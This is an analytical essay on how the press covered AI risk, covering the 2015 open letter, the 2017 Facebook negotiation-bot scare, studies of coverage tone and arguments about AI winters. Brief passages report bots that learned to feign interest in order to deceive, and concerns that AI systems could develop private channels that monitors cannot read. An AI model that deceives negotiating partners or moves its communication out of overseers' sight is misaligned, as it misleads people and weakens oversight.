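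The BBC's article, *Experts pledge to rein in AI research*, was better journalism, but its headline was worse. The body fairly summarised the hoped-for benefits, the short-term question of jobs and the long-term question of restraints on systems that run infrastructure. The signatories had asked for expanded research, though, not promised to rein it in as the headline claimed. The BBC also added material that did not come from the letter. Under the subheading "Rampant AI", it reused what Hawking had told it in December about the end of the human race, and it put a video of him at the top of the page.

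### A correction that went too far

Erik Sofge, who wrote about robots for Popular Science, attacked both stories within days. He described the letter as "a pretty bloodless affair" and the BBC's headline as a falsehood. He pointed out that neither outlet had quoted anyone who helped write the letter or the research document. He blamed speed in part, but he also thought reporters had a reason not to ask experts, who tend to spoil the story by saying there is no emergency. Reporters instead used quotations from Musk and Hawking, which were easy to get.

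Sofge interviewed Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist who had been in San Juan and had contributed to both texts. Selman told him that the letter was meant to calm the hysteria in the press and raise nearer-term concerns, such as a mortgage company's program that digs too deep into an applicant's data and breaks the law. He said that the popular press "goes for this really extreme angle of superintelligence", while the researchers wanted to show that this was one possible worry but "not that big of a worry for us". Viktoriya Krakovna, one of the institute's founders, was alarmed that reporters had written about almost nothing but superintelligence. She told Sofge that the institute had hoped to present AI researchers as "a community of responsible people".

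In *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing AI*, posted on Slashdot under the name malachiorion (2015), Sofge also accused technology reporters of getting the story wrong "on purpose". He had no evidence of intent, and his own remarks about speed explain the CNET and BBC stories well enough.

On 15 January, Musk announced that he would give $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial, in grants that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) would administer. In the video announcement, he said that one could construct scenarios in which human civilisation does not recover. Sofge updated his article the same day, admitting that he had "underplayed FLI's interest in taking immediate action related to superintelligence", or perhaps had underestimated how panicked Musk was.

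Sofge had been right about the letter but wrong about the institute. He had written that the researchers who worried about superintelligence were an extreme minority, and that the institute wanted the question explored without any particular urgency. Yet the institute's stated purpose, as quoted by Stop Killer Robots, was "to mitigate existential risks to humanity", and the long-term part of the research document covered loss of control. The BBC had correctly reported that the institute wanted to head off risks that could wipe out humanity. Selman's account of the letter's purpose was honest, but he was one contributor among many, and Sofge presented his view as the view of them all. Until the update, Sofge's readers would have thought that hardly anyone serious had fears like the enslavement that someone reading only CNET would have attributed to the whole profession.

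### How Facebook's programs learned to bargain

The second case began with an experiment in which Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, had two programs negotiate in typed English over how to share five to seven objects, a mixture of books, hats and balls. Each program had its own secret point values for the objects, which added up to ten for the whole collection. A ball might be worth three points to one program and nothing to the other. The researchers chose the values so that the programs could not both score ten, and both scored zero if they failed to agree.

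They trained the programs in two stages. First, they paid people to play the same game, collected 5,808 of the resulting conversations, and had a neural network imitate them. The network wrote fluent English but gave in too easily. In the second stage, a program practised against another program, and the researchers adjusted it after each conversation according to the points it had earned, a method called reinforcement learning. In essence, each word the program had produced received a credit:

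credit for a word = γ^(T − t) × (r − μ)

Here r is the number of points the program earned in that conversation, and μ is the running average of its points. T is the length of the conversation, t is the position of the word in it, and γ, which the researchers set at 0.95, gives later words more weight. If a program earned eight points against an average of six, its last word received a credit of 2 and a word ten places earlier received about 1.2. The training made words with positive credit more likely.

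The formula did not measure whether the words were good English. When a program learned by negotiating with a partner that had learned only from people, it still had to write something like English to get a deal. But when the researchers let both programs learn at once, each could adapt to the other's oddities, and any string of words would work if the partner had learned to respond to it. The two drifted into a shorthand. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, explained that saying "the" five times might mean wanting five copies of an item. One program produced "i i can i i i everything else", which meant roughly that it would take three things and the other could have the rest, according to Kahn's *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (2026).

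The researchers wanted programs that could bargain with people, so the shorthand was useless to them. To avoid it, they stopped the partner from learning, and after every four rounds of reinforcement learning they added a round of imitating human conversations. Lewis and colleagues mentioned the drift into shorthand only in passing, as their reason for keeping the partner fixed. They were much prouder of having programs try out possible continuations of a conversation before choosing a reply, which greatly improved the deals. When they tested their programs on people, few seemed to notice that they were dealing with a machine.

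### How the story grew

Reporters noticed the drift almost at once, and at first they wrote about it calmly. On 16 June 2017 the Poetry Foundation's *Machines Develop Non-Human Language* quoted an article by Adrienne LaFrance of The Atlantic, who had found "a buried line" in Facebook's report and called it "a remarkable glimpse at the future of language". A writer working on a follow-up emailed a linguist to ask whether the shorthand counted as language. The linguist called the questions sensible and printed his answers in Language Log's *balls have zero to me to me to me to me to*, a title he took from the programs' output.

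A month later, on 14 July, the design site Fast Co. Design published a longer article by Mark Wilson, who had interviewed both Batra and Mike Lewis, the paper's first author. Wilson gave the correct reason for the change. "Our interest was having bots who could talk to people," Lewis told him. But the headline was a question about whether "we" should stop AI from inventing languages, and the article opened by saying that the researchers had realised their bots were chattering in a new language. "Then they stopped it," Wilson wrote. Slashdot repeated both sentences in *Facebook's AI Keeps Inventing Languages That Humans Can't Understand*. They were true, but without Lewis's explanation readers were left to guess why the researchers had stopped it.

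Digital Journal's *Researchers shut down AI that invented its own language* rewrote Wilson's article. According to a summary of the Digital Journal story carried by EEJournal (2017) on 28 July, the researchers had shut the system down because it "prompted concerns we could lose control of AI". PC Gamer's *Facebook kills AI that invented its own language because English was slow* cited Digital Journal and added a line about "Stopping a Skynet scenario before it begins".

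The story then spread around the world in about three days. Sneha (2017), in *How The Story Of Facebook "Shutting" Its AI After Bots Invent Own*, traced one branch for the Indian fact-checking site BOOM. The website Inquisitr ran a version that referred to Skynet on 29 July, Tech Times linked to Inquisitr on the 30th, the news agency IANS cited Tech Times, and most of the Indian press took the story from IANS. In Britain, The Sun asked, "Are machines taking over?", and in Australia, Seven News announced an "artificial intelligence emergency", according to The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017). The technology site BGR claimed in a headline, quoted by Quartz, that Facebook's engineers had panicked and pulled the plug.

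The Independent contradicted itself. Its headline of 31 July, which survives in a repost by Kirkpatrick (2017), *Facebook’s artificial intelligence robots shut down after they start talking to each*, called two text programs robots. But what appears to be the rest of the article, reposted in Osho News' *FB shuts down AI robots after they start talking to each other*, includes a bracketed sentence explaining that the researchers had not panicked and simply wanted the programs to behave differently.

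### The researchers' replies

Batra responded the same day on his Facebook page, calling the coverage "clickbaity and irresponsible". He granted that programs inventing a language might sound alarming to outsiders, but said that researchers had published on the subject for decades and that a program trying to solve a task "will often find unintuitive ways to maximize reward". IANS, which had helped spread the false version, reported his complaint on 2 August (Business Standard, *Media coverage of Facebook AI malfunction irresponsible*). Facebook itself issued no statement, according to Sneha.

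Lewis replied through the fact-checking site Snopes. "There was no panic, and the project hasn't been shut down," he said. His team had stopped some experiments in which the programs misused English and had then run others. He added that if this was shutting down AI, every researcher in the field does it whenever they stop a job on a computer. When Sneha asked Wilson about the words "shut down", he thought the researchers had probably done so briefly to reprogram the system, but that "literalism is difficult" here. So the researchers had stopped some experiments, but the press had invented the fear.

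Researchers outside the experiment were blunter. Zachary Lipton, soon to join Carnegie Mellon University, told The Register that the programs were "no more sentient than a bowl of noodles, or your shoes". Ryan Lowe was an intern at the AI laboratory OpenAI, where other programs had developed a kind of Morse code. He called the phenomenon very general and "nothing to be concerned about".

This was fair comment on programs that could only divide up hats, but one reassurance was weaker than it looked. Snopes asked Lewis whether it was dangerous to let AI systems develop their own languages. He said no, because such systems "are always trying to achieve the goals that were given to them by people". The argument for AI risk starts from the same premise. The researchers had wanted good deals in plain English but had rewarded only the deals, which is the mistake Russell and colleagues described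 in their vacuum cleaner example. Here it wasted a few experiments. Looking back in February 2026, Kahn thought the 2017 headlines had been misleading, but also that future systems trained mainly by reinforcement learning would quite likely develop private ways of communicating that people would struggle to monitor.

People were still sharing the false version on social media in July 2021, after the replies, with pictures of scary-looking robots, according to Misbar's *Facebook Did Not Shut Down Chatbots Out of Panic* (2021). Kahn returned to the story because of a new scare about Moltbook, a social network for AI programs, where some of the programs had appeared to ask for private channels. Batra told him that coverage of the 2017 experiment was no doubt among the texts those programs had learned from, and that their messages echoed it.

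### What went wrong both times

In both cases, most of the alarming stories came from writers who had not spoken to the researchers. The researchers were available, since Tegmark's name was at the foot of the letter and both Lewis and Batra had talked to Wilson. But interviews did not guarantee accuracy. Gizmodo found a British tabloid that quoted a robotics professor, who said that similar technology in military robots "could be lethal". Wilson, even after interviewing Lewis and Batra, mistakenly called the method a "generative adversarial network", which is a different technique.

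Gizmodo repeated that slip in the very article that debunked the scare, which helps to show that even sceptical outlets were copying earlier coverage. In 2015, CNET's "sociopathic" had spread the same way, into The Mary Sue's *A.I. Experts Sign Open Letter*, whose full headline ended with the words "a Sociopathic Nightmare". Each writer worked from the previous version rather than from the letter or the paper. They had some reason to make the story a little stronger and no reason to restore a qualification that had already been dropped.

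Old remarks by famous people gave the stories weight. IT Pro's *Stephen Hawking signs open letter against AI "pitfalls"* repeated Musk's remark at MIT three months earlier about the biggest existential threat. In 2017, the quarrel between Musk and Mark Zuckerberg did the same. Gadgets 360's *Facebook Shuts Down AI System After Bots Create Language Humans Can't Understand* began with Musk's remark that Zuckerberg's understanding was limited, then reported that "things got out of hand" at Zuckerberg's company. IANS wrote that the incident had happened days after the quarrel, but Facebook had described the bots' language drift on 14 June, almost six weeks before the quarrel. Snopes thought it was probably no coincidence that the chatbot story took off in the same month that Musk warned American state governors that AI posed an "existential threat".

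Film images completed the shift to killer robots. IFLScience illustrated the open letter with a picture whose caption said leading thinkers wanted to prevent "the creation of terminators", and The Mary Sue used HAL 9000. HotHardware illustrated its chatbot story, *Facebook Shuts Down AI System After It Continued To Communicate In A*, with a Terminator, only a few months before LeCun told The Verge that such pictures were becoming less common. Editors had other choices, as the news agency AFP showed when it headlined its report on the letter *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015) and listed weapons, driverless cars and loss of control as subjects that the signatories thought deserved more research. We cannot tell from two notorious cases how many editors chose as AFP did.

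The two organisations also bore some of the blame. The Future of Life Institute held its meeting in secret and then put out a letter with Hawking's and Musk's names on it. Its announcement, *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015), lists the CNET and BBC stories as sample coverage, next to Sofge's attack on them. On the secret language, Facebook had written in its June blog post that the programs "developed their own language for negotiating", and that they could "think intelligently about what to say". Lewis and colleagues had written in italics that their programs had "learnt to deceive", meaning that a program sometimes feigned interest in a worthless item so that it could give the item up later. Lipton told The Register that the large corporate laboratories bore some of the responsibility, because they promoted their results in a way most scientists would once have found unbecoming.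 The Register noted that Facebook had recently advertised for an editor to run campaigns about its advances in AI.

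## Was the coverage as one-sided as they said?

The stories about the open letter and the Facebook chatbots are famous because they were so bad, which makes them a poor guide to the rest of the press coverage of AI. Several teams have studied the wider coverage through content analysis, classifying and counting what a large number of articles say. Most found that newspaper coverage of AI during the years of the dispute was fairly positive.

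The researchers who complained had the opposite impression. LeCun remembered a Terminator on every article, and Etzioni told his audience at Stevens that newspapers constantly printed headlines about AI wiping people out. Zachary Lipton, then a doctoral student, wrote *The AI Misinformation Epidemic*, a post on the blog Approximately Correct about "charlatans" who misinformed the public. A reader commented that he was exaggerating the problem, and that journalists consistently distinguished the specialised programs of the day from the general AI of the future. Lipton replied that "the majority of the coverage is rubbish", but neither he nor the reader offered a count.

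### Thirty years of The New York Times

Fast and Horvitz (2017), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, studied every New York Times article published between January 1986 and the middle of 2016, more than 3 million in total. (Eric Horvitz, of Microsoft, is the colleague Etzioni quoted in his Stevens lecture.) They extracted the more than 8,000 paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". Through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, they paid three people to rate each paragraph's attitude to the future of AI on a five-point scale from pessimistic to optimistic. The raters also ticked any hopes and concerns they found in the paragraph from a list that included better healthcare, lost jobs and loss of control. An article counted as optimistic if its average rating was above three and pessimistic if it was below.

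Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the thirty years, and both kinds multiplied after 2009. The readers agreed only about 70 per cent of the time on whether a text was optimistic or pessimistic, but random disagreement would push the ratio towards one to one, so it can't explain why optimistic articles were more common.

This is hard to reconcile with Etzioni's "all the time", at least for one newspaper, but it fits LeCun's complaint about hype rather well. Fast and Horvitz counted enthusiasm about a breakthrough in deep learning as optimism, whether or not the enthusiasm was justified. They could have counted an article as optimistic for claiming that deep learning works just like the brain, the description LeCun liked least.

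Fast and Horvitz's other main result supports the researchers' complaint: the share of AI articles that mentioned loss of control had more than tripled since the 1980s. They defined this concern as people losing control of powerful AI systems and gave "Skynet or 'Ex Machina' scenarios" as examples. Of their categories, it comes closest to measuring how often articles used Terminator framing in their text.

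The evidence for the tripling is thin. Fast and Horvitz found only 231 mentions of loss of control in thirty years, fewer than three for every hundred paragraphs they collected. Because the mentions were so rare, they accepted a paragraph if just one of its three readers had marked it as a mention. They had tested that rule on a different concern, military uses of AI, by checking for themselves every paragraph that at least one reader had marked. Of those, 81 per cent expressed the concern. Requiring two readers to agree removed all the mistakes but lost 41 per cent of the genuine cases, and requiring all three lost 82 per cent.

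This test could not have shown that the one-vote rule missed anything, because Fast and Horvitz checked only paragraphs that at least one reader had ticked. They also did not repeat the test for loss of control, which is probably harder to recognise than a robot soldier. If the readers were equally reliable on both subjects, about 44 of the 231 mentions would be mistakes. A steady rate of mistakes would flatten a rising trend rather than create one, so the small number of early articles is a more serious weakness. A few more or fewer articles in the 1980s could change "tripled" to "doubled" or "quadrupled".

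Fast and Horvitz also looked for the trend on Reddit. They trained a program on their readers' judgements and ran it on every post from 2010 to 2015 that mentioned artificial intelligence. When they checked 100 posts by hand, the program's precision was 80 per cent. Talk of losing control rose on Reddit much as it had in the newspaper, so the rise was probably real, although its size is uncertain.

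Some of the coverage was about researchers' own debates rather than film plots or celebrities. Fast and Horvitz quote a 2009 article reporting that a group of computer scientists was debating whether to limit research that might lead to "loss of human control". The newspaper's subject keywords also suggest that coverage was mixed. "Doomsday" was among those most closely tied to AI between 2010 and 2015, but so were "driverless vehicles" and "start-ups", though a keyword needed only two AI articles to qualify. The link between AI and "science fiction" was strongest in the early 1990s, long before Musk mentioned *The Terminator* on CNBC.

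### Other newspapers, other measures

Colin Garvey and Chandler Maskal tested the complaint in *Sentiment Analysis of the News Media on Artificial Intelligence* (2020). "Terminator Syndrome" was their name for the belief that negative coverage, especially pictures from the film, caused the public's worries about AI. They ran news from 1956 to 2018 through a Google program that scores the emotional tone of a text, and found no support for the claim that coverage was negative.

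Their method is weaker than paying people to read the articles. Fast and Horvitz had warned that ordinary sentiment analysis does not capture optimism or pessimism about AI. A calm article about human extinction may score as neutral, and a cheerful one about detecting cancer may score as negative because of words such as "tumour" and "death". An average over six decades could also hide three years of negative coverage. Measuring whether coverage is negative also does not show how often it used the Terminator.

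Garvey was not neutral either, though he was no promoter of AI. He wrote in his doctoral thesis, *Averting a.i. catastrophe* (2019), that AI scientists and entrepreneurs had long dismissed public concerns as the fears of "an ignorant public duped by an unscrupulous media", and that growing evidence supported those concerns. If the press had not been negative, the scientists could no longer blame it for the public's worries.

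In *An Industry-Led Debate*, a 2018 study for the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism in Oxford, Brennen and Nielsen analysed eight months of reporting on AI in six mainstream British news outlets. They concluded that coverage often amplified companies' self-interested claims about the value of AI. Right-leaning outlets stressed economics and geopolitics, and left-leaning ones ethics and discrimination. Nielsen wrote in a 2024 Nieman Lab essay, *How uncritical news coverage feeds the AI hype machine*, that nearly 60 per cent of the articles were about an industry product, initiative or announcement. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities.

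These figures show who set the agenda, not the tone of the coverage. The Skynet versions of the chatbot story were about research at a large company, so a researcher counting this way might well have classed them as industry coverage. Still, the result makes it hard to believe that hostile robots dominated British coverage of AI. *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers* (Chuan, Tsai and Cho, 2019) examined five major US newspapers from 2009 to 2018, a period that includes the whole dispute, and again found that business was one of the main topics.

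Nielsen's essay also cites a review of 30 published studies, in which Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues found "largely positive evaluations and economic framing" in most of the research. But he wrote that many technologists complained to him privately about the coverage, and that several called it relentlessly negative and obsessed with killer robots. He granted that some articles carried a still from a *Terminator* film.

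### What health researchers thought they were reading

In a small study, *Population health AI researchers' perceptions of the public portrayal of AI*, Samuel, Diedericks and Derrick (2020) compared researchers' impressions with a sample of the coverage. They interviewed ten researchers in Britain and eight in Canada in 2019. The interviews were meant to cover research ethics, but nine of the British researchers and four of the Canadians brought up exaggeration in public accounts of AI. One said that reporters wrote about AI as though "it's from the films". Some thought the press oversold the benefits, while others complained of exaggerated stories in which AI replaces doctors or a robot tells people what to do.

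Samuel and her co-authors collected 90 newspaper articles about AI in health, 79 of them British, published between July 2018 and July 2019. They classed 78 articles (86.7 per cent) as positive, eight as balanced and four as negative. Fifty of the 90 described AI without words such as "could" or "possibly", as if it already worked. Several newspapers covered a system for detecting dementia, the *Daily Mail* under the headline "Hi-tech computers detect dementia years in advance". Most of them said little or nothing about how few patients the researchers had studied.

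So the interviewees were right about the exaggeration but mostly wrong about its direction. Samuel and colleagues thought the interviewees had probably formed their impression from reporting on AI in general rather than on health. One remark supports this. An interviewee who spoke soberly about his or her own work said of AI in another field, "I really do think of it as a potential weapon." Researchers may, like the public, learn about neighbouring fields from the press.

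The comparison has limits. Eighteen volunteers can't represent a whole profession, and newspapers are most likely to write about AI as a cure when the subject is health. The coding rule favoured "positive", because an article that mentioned harms only briefly still counted as positive. The articles also appeared after LeCun, Ng and Etzioni had made their complaints.

A larger study of a still narrower subject had a similar result. Frost and Carter (2020), in *Reporting of screening and diagnostic AI*, coded 136 items on AI for screening and diagnosis from the year to March 2020, mostly news articles but also some press releases. All but one mentioned benefits, and only nine mentioned ethical, legal or social problems. Six presented the technology as a Pandora's box or a Frankenstein's monster, a category that would have included comparisons to the Terminator. Frost and Carter suspected that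 the press was more positive about medical AI than about AI in general.

### After ChatGPT

Coverage looks less favorable after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, although the later studies use methods too different to combine their results into a single trend. *A Longitudinal Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Coverage in Technology-Focused News Media* (2025) covers 22,230 articles published between 2006 and July 2024 in ten technology outlets, including CNET, Gizmodo, Wired and The Verge. A language model estimated how positive, neutral and negative each article was. The tone was generally positive throughout, but from late 2022 the positive and negative shares both rose while the neutral share shrank. The model was trained on about 58 million tweets and, like Google's program, it measures feeling rather than expectations about AI.

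General news coverage looks more negative. According to Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, a study of British headlines from early 2023 found that only 13 per cent were about positive uses of AI, and that headlines tended to focus on "impending dangers". *The guarded engagement loop* summarises a large study of headlines around the world. Most were neutral, but negative headlines outnumbered positive ones, and about 24 per cent of headlines from richer countries were negative.

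Musk's comparison of AI with nuclear weapons has also become common. Two researchers at Manchester and Groningen read AI coverage in The New York Times, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo* from June 2020 to September 2023, and found that all three often compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate impacts. One of the researchers, João Magalhães, rejected the charge that journalists had systematically hyped AI, but thought they had served the interests of the large technology companies by presenting it as inevitable (University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*).

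Coverage also varies by country. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) reports that countries differ in which AI risks their press covers, with no clear difference only for privacy and security. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026) found that North American stories about AI were 15.1 percentage points more likely than stories from elsewhere to convey a cautionary lesson. Much of that gap, though not all, disappeared once the analysis allowed for the more negative tone of North American stories. The complaint that the press mainly frightens people about AI therefore fits coverage in 2023 better than in 2015, and in North America better than in most other places.

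### Which stories people saw

Even for 2014 to 2017, the measured tone and the researchers' impressions can both be accurate, because the best evidence of tone comes from one broadsheet, The New York Times, while many of the worst chatbot stories came from tabloids and websites. The Times may not represent other serious papers either. *Partisan Media Sentiment Toward Artificial Intelligence*, a study of 7,840 American articles, found that liberal-leaning outlets were more averse to AI than conservative-leaning ones, largely because they worried more about social bias. The sample ran from May 2019 to May 2021 and included the Times on the liberal side, according to Virginia Tech's *How certain media talk about AI* (2023). If the same was true a few years earlier, conservative papers were more favorable to AI than the Times was. That would further weaken the complaint about serious newspapers,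 but it isn't evidence about The Sun or Inquisitr.

An average also gives every article the same weight, even though some are read more than others. In a study of news in general, Brian Knutson of Stanford compared the tone of news organisations' social media posts with how widely they spread, and found that "it's the negative, highly arousing stories that get the most traffic" (Stanford HAI's *The data behind your doom scroll*). Lipton had noticed a similar imbalance in his own subject, where articles about deep learning drew roughly ten times as many readers as other data science stories.

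If, for example, one AI article in ten was alarming and each alarming article had ten times as many readers as each of the others, ten of every 19 readings would be of an alarming article. Most of what people read would be alarming even though most articles were not. Nobody has measured the real numbers for 2014 to 2017. Rutgers Bloustein School's *Samuel and Colleagues Examine the Rise of AI Phobia* (2025) (a different Samuel) describes a study of nearly 70,000 AI headlines that starts from a similar idea, that frightening headlines can influence people even when they are a small part of the coverage.

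The number of both optimistic and pessimistic articles also grew after 2009, so a researcher would have come across far more pessimistic ones in 2015 than in 2005, even if the ratio had not changed.

### The pictures

LeCun's "100 percent" was about pictures, but the studies described so far scored text. A calm article about speech recognition would have counted as harmless in all of them, even with a picture of a metal skull at the top. In *The robot or the brain?*, a short project description, Lock called the evidence that news articles show AI as humanoid robots or brains "anecdotal" and wrote that content analyses of AI images were lacking.

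The closest thing to a test is a 2025 study from Germany, *More than humanoid robots and cyborgs?*, in which Leidecker-Sandmann, Lüders and colleagues classified 818 images from articles about AI published in six German print media in 2019, 2022 and 2023. People, rather than robots, were the dominant subject. The earliest images appeared more than a year after LeCun said that Terminators were becoming less common, so the result is consistent with both his account and the possibility that he had exaggerated all along.

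Stories about AI's dangers may differ from other AI coverage. *Robots and Code*, a study of how selected articles in the German quality press illustrated the risks of AI between January and September 2024, describes a habit of using robots, androids and other science-fiction images. If robots appear mostly in such stories, a laboratory director whom reporters call about each new scare could see them constantly, while an ordinary reader of the business pages rarely would.

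To test a looser version of LeCun's claim, that a large share of articles carried a Terminator and that the share was falling by 2017, someone would have to draw a random sample of AI articles for each year from about 2012 to 2017, with tabloids and websites included. Two people would sort the main picture of each article independently into film Terminators, other film robots, generic humanoids, real machines, people, and no picture. The number of articles needed for each year follows from the usual formula:

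n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) ÷ e²

Estimating the share of articles that used the Terminator to within five percentage points, at 95 per cent confidence, would take at most about 385 articles a year, the number needed if the true share is one half. That is fewer than 2,500 articles for the six years. The coders would need to report stories about danger separately and weight articles by readership or the number of times they were shared, where those figures survive. They would also need the pages as they first appeared, from web archives and scanned newspapers, because text-only databases omit the pictures LeCun complained about.

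## Could frightening headlines have brought another AI winter?

LeCun warned journalists about AI winters before Hawking and Musk issued any of their warnings. In a 2013 post on the social network Google+, he wrote that AI had "'died' about four times in five decades because of hype". People had made wild claims, often to impress investors or funding agencies, and then could not deliver. "Backlash ensued," he wrote. This had already happened to neural networks twice, in the late 1960s and the mid-1990s. Marcus (2014) quoted the post in *Hyping Artificial Intelligence, Yet Again*, published in The New Yorker on 1 January 2014, and called it a kind of open letter to the media.

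Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, objected to enthusiastic coverage rather than alarming coverage. The New York Times had just announced on its front page that computers could now learn from their own mistakes, and that this would transform the digital world. Marcus replied that the idea went back to the perceptron, a simple neural network that Frank Rosenblatt built in 1957, which the Times had covered under the headline "New Navy Device Learns by Doing". LeCun also warned reporters about flattering stories, telling them to ignore any start-up that claimed 90 per cent accuracy on some random task, and to be even more suspicious if it claimed to copy the principles of the human brain.

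LeCun explained himself more fully the next month in an interview on the data science site KDnuggets (Piatetsky, 2014, *Part 2 of the Interview with Yann LeCun*). He compared research to driving in thick fog. A new technique feels like an open highway, but the driver cannot see that it is really a parking lot with a brick wall at the far end. He said every new wave of AI had brought "unbounded optimism, irrational hype, and a backlash". He listed five methods that had gone this way and said that deep learning, which he had helped create, might be next. He added that none of the five was a complete failure, because each left useful tools. On his account, promising too much can lead to an AI winter even when the research is good.

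### What ended the money before

The early history of the field supports him. In 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the founders of AI, told a meeting of operations researchers that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music. *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* (Garvey, 2018) reports that the mathematician Richard Bellman called the predictions "magnificent" but "not scientific writing". It also reports that they impressed the Pentagon's new research agency, ARPA (later DARPA), which then funded Simon, Newell and other pioneers at unprecedented levels for a decade. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, thirty years later than predicted.

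Hans Moravec, who worked in the field at the time, recalled that researchers had been much too optimistic in their first proposals to ARPA and had delivered considerably less than they promised. They felt they could not promise less in the next proposal than in the first, "so they promised more". By the early 1970s, Moravec said, the agency had decided to teach some of them a lesson and was cutting contracts worth two million dollars a year to almost nothing.

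Other funders had reached similar conclusions. In 1966 a US advisory committee concluded that no machine had translated general scientific text and that none would soon, and the government cancelled its funding for translation projects. In Britain the Science Research Council asked the mathematician James Lighthill to review the whole field. *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) published his review with comments from four other scientists. Lighthill wrote that no part of the field had produced the "major impact" that had been promised. The British government then ended its support for AI research in all but two universities, according to one of the histories that Muehlhauser (2016) collected for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy.

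A DARPA speech programme shows that a funder could be disappointed even when the research went fairly well. In 1971 Lawrence Roberts, who ran the agency's computing office, wanted a system that could handle 10,000 English words spoken by anyone. His advisers recommended 1,000 words, a quiet room and a limited number of speakers. Roberts committed $3 million a year for five years and meant to pay for five more. Carnegie Mellon's HARPY system came closest to the goals and may have exceeded them. But nobody had fully settled at the start how to test the systems, and some DARPA managers concluded that the programme had failed. The agency ended it without funding the second five years, according to the National Academies' *Developments in Artificial Intelligence*.

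AI winters had other causes besides broken promises. An American law known as the Mansfield Amendment pushed DARPA towards research with a direct military purpose, which made basic research harder to fund whatever its results. Funding for neural network research dwindled after 1969, when Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book proving that simple versions had severe limits. Historians also disagree about when the first winter took place. Muehlhauser notes that the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson thought overall funding held up in the 1970s and called the decade from 1975 "boomtimes". But none of these histories lists public fear of machines among the causes.

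The second AI winter began with the commercial failure of expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. They had become profitable around 1980, and by 1986 one that configured orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, puts investment at around $1 billion in 1985 alone and explains why it stopped. The programs became unreliable on problems near the limits of their rules, could not learn, and were expensive to build and maintain. Cheaper general-purpose computers also overtook the special machines that ran them. Customers came to regard expert systems as a failed technology, and research funding fell along with commercial investment.

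In a 1984 panel at the field's main American conference, Drew McDermott of Yale described a worst case that some people were already calling the "AI Winter" (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985, *The Dark Ages of AI*). In that scenario, the government's projects would collapse, every start-up would fail, and researchers would hurriedly rename their work because nobody could get money for anything connected with AI.

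The panel disagreed about who could bring this about. Roger Schank, also of Yale, said, "I think the press is completely and utterly irrelevant." He was afraid of large companies, which were setting up AI groups staffed by people with little training in AI. When those groups produced less than expected, he predicted, the companies' presidents would complain to senior Pentagon officials, and research would suffer. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon doubted that disappointment would end the funding. He thought that a customer whose program was helpful, but less so than he had hoped, would simply become better informed. Events proved him too hopeful about the 1980s, but his objection explains why an exaggerated newspaper story does not lead straight to a winter, since somebody with money must first believe the story, pay for what it promises, and then feel cheated.

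### The argument from fear

LeCun argues that hype raises expectations, and that funders withdraw when AI fails to meet them. People who disliked the coverage of Musk and Hawking often confused this with another argument, that frightening stories about how capable AI will become make funders and the public unwilling to pay for it in the first place.

The clearest argument that frightening headlines could hurt AI funding came from outside the laboratories, from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that campaigns for faster technological progress. At a public debate ITIF hosted in June 2015, its president, Robert Atkinson, said that when experts express concern about intelligent machines, some policymakers and journalists seize on visions of a robot apocalypse, which could limit government funding for AI, according to IDG News Service's *Robot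 apocalypse unlikely, but researchers need to understand AI risks* (2015). InsideSources reported that he wanted the country to double or triple its AI research and thought apocalyptic talk pushed it in the opposite direction.

Atkinson put this more strongly in December 2015, when ITIF nominated the "alarmists" for its annual Luddite Award. He wrote that the negative campaign against AI "could potentially dry up funding for AI research", except for money to control AI rather than enable it. He asked what legislator would want to be known as "the godfather of the technology that destroyed the human race". The Kurzweil Library's *AI ‘alarmists’ nominated for 2015 ‘Luddite Award’* (2015) printed both remarks. When the alarmists won in January, ITIF (2016) quoted Atkinson as saying that doomsday talk "spooks policymakers and the public" and was likely to erode support for research. In a report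 that June, ITIF warned that "a click-hungry media" was amplifying the critics and that policymakers might try to slow AI down.

Atkinson's reasoning has some merit, because most of the public money for AI in the United States had come from one agency, and a few frightened legislators could have done real damage. But he was making a prediction, and the legislator in his example was hypothetical.

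Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark replied within days in *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites* (2015), pointing out that the field had received more investment than ever during the two years in which the debate over its risks had heated up. They also accused Atkinson of seeming to suggest that researchers should hide possible dangers rather than risk losing money. They thought funding was more likely to suffer from an actual failure, such as the "Flash Crash", a sudden collapse of share prices in which automated trading played a part. Similar accidents, they wrote, could damage confidence in AI and slow research.

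A 2019 essay republished by UNU-MERIT, a research institute in Maastricht, merges the two arguments. It blames both the "hyperbole" of investors and the "hysteria" of Hawking and Musk, and warns that the resulting debate could bring stifling regulation, loss of trust and another AI winter like that of the 1980s. But disappointment caused the 1980s winter, as the essay itself says, so the episode is evidence about the effects of hyperbole but not of hysteria.

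### Had fear ever cost AI its funding?

The closest thing to an early example involves IBM, whose engineer Nathaniel Rochester helped organise the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, where the field got its name. IT Jungle (2014), a trade newsletter, relates that Rochester came home with exciting news that frightened IBM's customers, because people at the workshop had announced that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. IBM did become less enthusiastic about AI. The National Academies' history mentions an internal report from about 1960 that strongly opposed broad support for the field, though without giving its reasons.

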